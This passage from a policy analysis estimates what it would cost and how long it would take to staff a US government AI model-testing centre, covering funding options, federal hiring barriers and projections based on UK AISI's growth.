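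At the Institute for Progress' rates, the 84 staff in the middle case would cost about $38 million a year, and the 130 staff needed for three full teams would cost about $59 million. The $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act would pay for about 44 people, who by the formula could test roughly 13 models a year at 40 person-weeks each. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI similarly told Transformer that the centre could do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

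The Institute for Progress also lists ways to raise money without a new appropriation. The Commerce Department could use a fund for one-time expenses, which might support the centre until regular funding catches up. Other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff, but the think tank considers these two measures piecemeal and not enough even for its minimal version of the centre. It also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropies could pay for some activities, though this would make the testers partly dependent on the companies they test.

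Extra funding doesn't quickly produce more testers. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes this to pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make new employees sell their investments. It proposes a special authority for hiring AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists. A reserve could suit testing unusually well because it would supply extra people when several models are released close together, though reservists who work for AI companies would have conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes avoiding the federal pay rules altogether by creating a research centre that can recruit from the same pools as industry.

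UK AISI grew from about 30 technical staff in May 2024 to about 100 in December 2025, or by almost four people a month. At that pace the American centre would need about 15 months to reach 84 people and 27 months to reach 130. If it started now, it would have its three teams in early 2029, when Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 78 new models a year will cross 10^26 FLOP.
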